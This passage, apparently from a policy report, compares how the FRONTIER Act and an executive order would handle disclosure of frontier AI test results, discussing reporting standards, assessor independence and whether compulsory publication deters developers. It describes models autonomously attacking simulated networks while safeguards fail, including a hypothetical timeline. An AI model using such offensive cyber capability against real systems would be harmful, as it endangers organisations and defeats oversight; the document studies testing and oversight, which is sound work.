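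A cloud company generally needs FedRAMP authorisation to sell to federal agencies, so it has a strong commercial reason to accept the tests and the public listing. But a frontier developer can sell its model to almost anyone without taking part in the voluntary framework. FedRAMP also checks mainly for known security measures, such as encryption and control over who can log in. AI testers are often looking for abilities that nobody has seen before, and these would not fit in a list of passes and failures.

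### Standards for what a report contains

A duty to publish does not guarantee a useful report. A developer could meet a loosely worded duty with a page stating that testers had found "some areas for improvement". Reporting standards can prevent this by listing the facts readers need to interpret a result.

STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. It covers how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they tried to get the best performance from the model, and how people did on comparable tasks. It does not require testers to publish the dangerous questions. UK AISI voluntarily disclosed that the network Claude Mythos Preview attacked had no defenders, and similar rules for cyber tests would have required it to do so.

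The FRONTIER Act's rules on content are less detailed. Assessors have to describe their methods, scope and access, which provides some of the same information, and developers have to publish parts of their own reports in machine-readable form. But two assessors could use different tests and report their results differently, so a customer might still be unable to compare two companies.

Under the July text, each company hires and pays its own assessor, which could also affect what the assessor reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. An assessor that lost one of these labs as a client because of a harsh report would lose about a fifth of its market. The bill requires assessors to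 be independent of the industry and lets the government revoke their licences, which should help, but a cautious assessor could still put its frankest comments in the confidential annex that the bill allows.

### One finding under two sets of rules

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model to the public on 20 March 2029. In a test that ends on 1 March, the model takes over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and its safeguards don't stop it. The table compares the FRONTIER Act's July text with Executive Order 14409 as Liu would change it. It assumes that the test under the FRONTIER Act is part of a six-monthly assessment.

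| Date in 2029 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Executive Order 14409 with Liu's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | The private assessor is already at work | Officials get access to the model; the criteria for trusted partners are already public |
| 1 March | The assessor sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department | The research centre gives its results to the security agencies |
| 5 March | No disclosure due | Trusted partners get the model; the agencies may have told the company about the finding |
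| 15 March | The company must tell the assessor how it will fix the problem | No disclosure due |
| 20 March | The company releases the model and publishes its own report on it | The company releases the model |
| 22 March | The assessor must tell the company whether the fix is adequate | No disclosure due |
| 31 March | The company must publish the assessor's report, with redactions | No disclosure due |

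Under the FRONTIER Act, the first customers would have to wait up to 11 days after the launch for the assessor's report. The company could launch two days before the assessor's opinion on the repair was due. If the assessor thought the danger was catastrophic and imminent, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could block the launch. In most other cases, the July text would let the company go ahead.

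The company could try to remove the figure of six in ten from the published report on grounds of public safety. If a state attorney general objected on 10 April, the under secretary would have until 10 May to decide, by which time the model would have been on sale for seven weeks.

Timing would matter even more if the assessor discovered the problem between regular reports. Suppose it realised on 1 May that its favourable March report was wrong. The company and the Commerce Department would hear about the error by 8 May. The next regular report might not be due until 1 September, and the company could wait until 1 October to publish it. The public might not learn about the weakness for five months, whereas it would have learned within a month if the assessor had found the problem in time for the March report.

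Under the executive order, the public might never read the finding. A bank or power company that met the published criteria could get the model 15 days before the public and prepare its defences. The FRONTIER Act does not offer this early access. The order lets officials decide what to share, so the company might get the model without the test result. A small hospital outside the scheme would get neither early access nor a report.

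Officials could in principle give exposed organisations early access to a model and still require the developer to publish an assessment by launch day. In this example, the company would have to publish the report 11 days sooner than the July text requires, or delay the launch by 11 days.

### Whether publication would drive developers away

The main objection to compulsory publication is that testing is still voluntary. A company that knows every bad result will be published can decline to hand over its next model, and the government would know less than it does now. The Congressional Research Service warned that the executive order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It added that companies that join may face more searching questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. Publication would give them another reason not to take part.

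No systematic study appears to have examined whether publishing findings makes companies less cooperative, so the evidence comes from a few cases. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their partnerships after the 2024 reports on their models, which included unflattering results on Claude's safeguards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, before the halt on public reports. But CAISI had published only two reports on American models by then, and no known rule required it to publish more, so the companies may have expected little to be published about their models.

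The British record is a better test of the objection, because UK AISI has published critical findings on American models throughout 2026. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released four weeks after UK AISI's incident report on Mythos 5, and this gives the objection some support. But Anthropic had also paused some external cyber tests after the incident, so it may have been worried about safety rather than publicity. Later in the autumn, it gave UK AISI a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, knowing that the institute was likely to publish. The other interruption, in September, followed a White House request and had no known connection with any report.

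There is no visible sign that companies became more willing to share their models after the United States halted publication of test results, as they might have if publicity had been a serious deterrent. However, the public has no figures showing whether they did.

None of these cases involved compulsory publication. UK AISI can delay a report or leave out a sensitive result, and developers know this. A rule that removed that discretion could have a stronger effect. Industry groups opposed the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), but so did civil-society and labour groups, and the bill covered far more than publication. A company also loses much less by opposing a bill than by giving up free expert testing that finds dozens of weaknesses.

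The most direct reply to the objection is to make testing compulsory as well, as all three main proposals in Congress would do in some form. Developers could not then avoid publication by refusing tests, but they could still cooperate less. A company might answer only the exact questions that testers asked, or send its least helpful engineers to meetings. UK AISI and CAISI have done some of their best work with private tools and details of safeguards that companies chose to share. The FRONTIER Act gives assessors a right to records, staff and systems, with heavy penalties for refusal, but penalties cannot make engineers volunteer useful hints.

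If testing stays voluntary, a narrower rule would carry less risk than requiring a full report, because developers would have less to fear from it. The testing body could publish the name of each released model it had tested, the areas covered, and whether any serious weakness remained at launch. It could withhold scores for a fixed period while the developer fixed the weaknesses. If it also listed the frontier models it had not received, a developer that withdrew would have to explain to customers why it had not submitted its model.
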